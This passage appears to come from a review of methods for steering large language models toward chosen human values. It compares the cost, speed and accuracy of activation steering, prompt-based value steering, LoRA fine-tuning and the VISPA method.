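Jin and colleagues needed less than about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card to prepare each value direction, whereas fine-tuning a model for one value took up to 10 hours on a more powerful data-centre card. Running a steered model can still be slow if the method has to generate extra text. VISPA takes 37 to 46 seconds to write its six comments, plus about seven seconds to select the values.

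Prompting needs no training and no access to a model's internals, so it works on closed models such as Gemini. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) provides a way to score how far a candidate prompt shifts a model's responses towards chosen Schwartz values, so developers can compare prompts before trying anything more invasive. Prompts also handle several values easily, because they can state which value takes priority. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test, removing the instruction about lower-priority values reduced the match in Llama from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as for the whole profile.

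LoRA fine-tuning, like steering, needs an open model. VISPA needs one only to write the comments, so the final model can be closed. With ChatGPT as the final model, VISPA raised accuracy on the value judgments from 65.6 to 68.7 percent.
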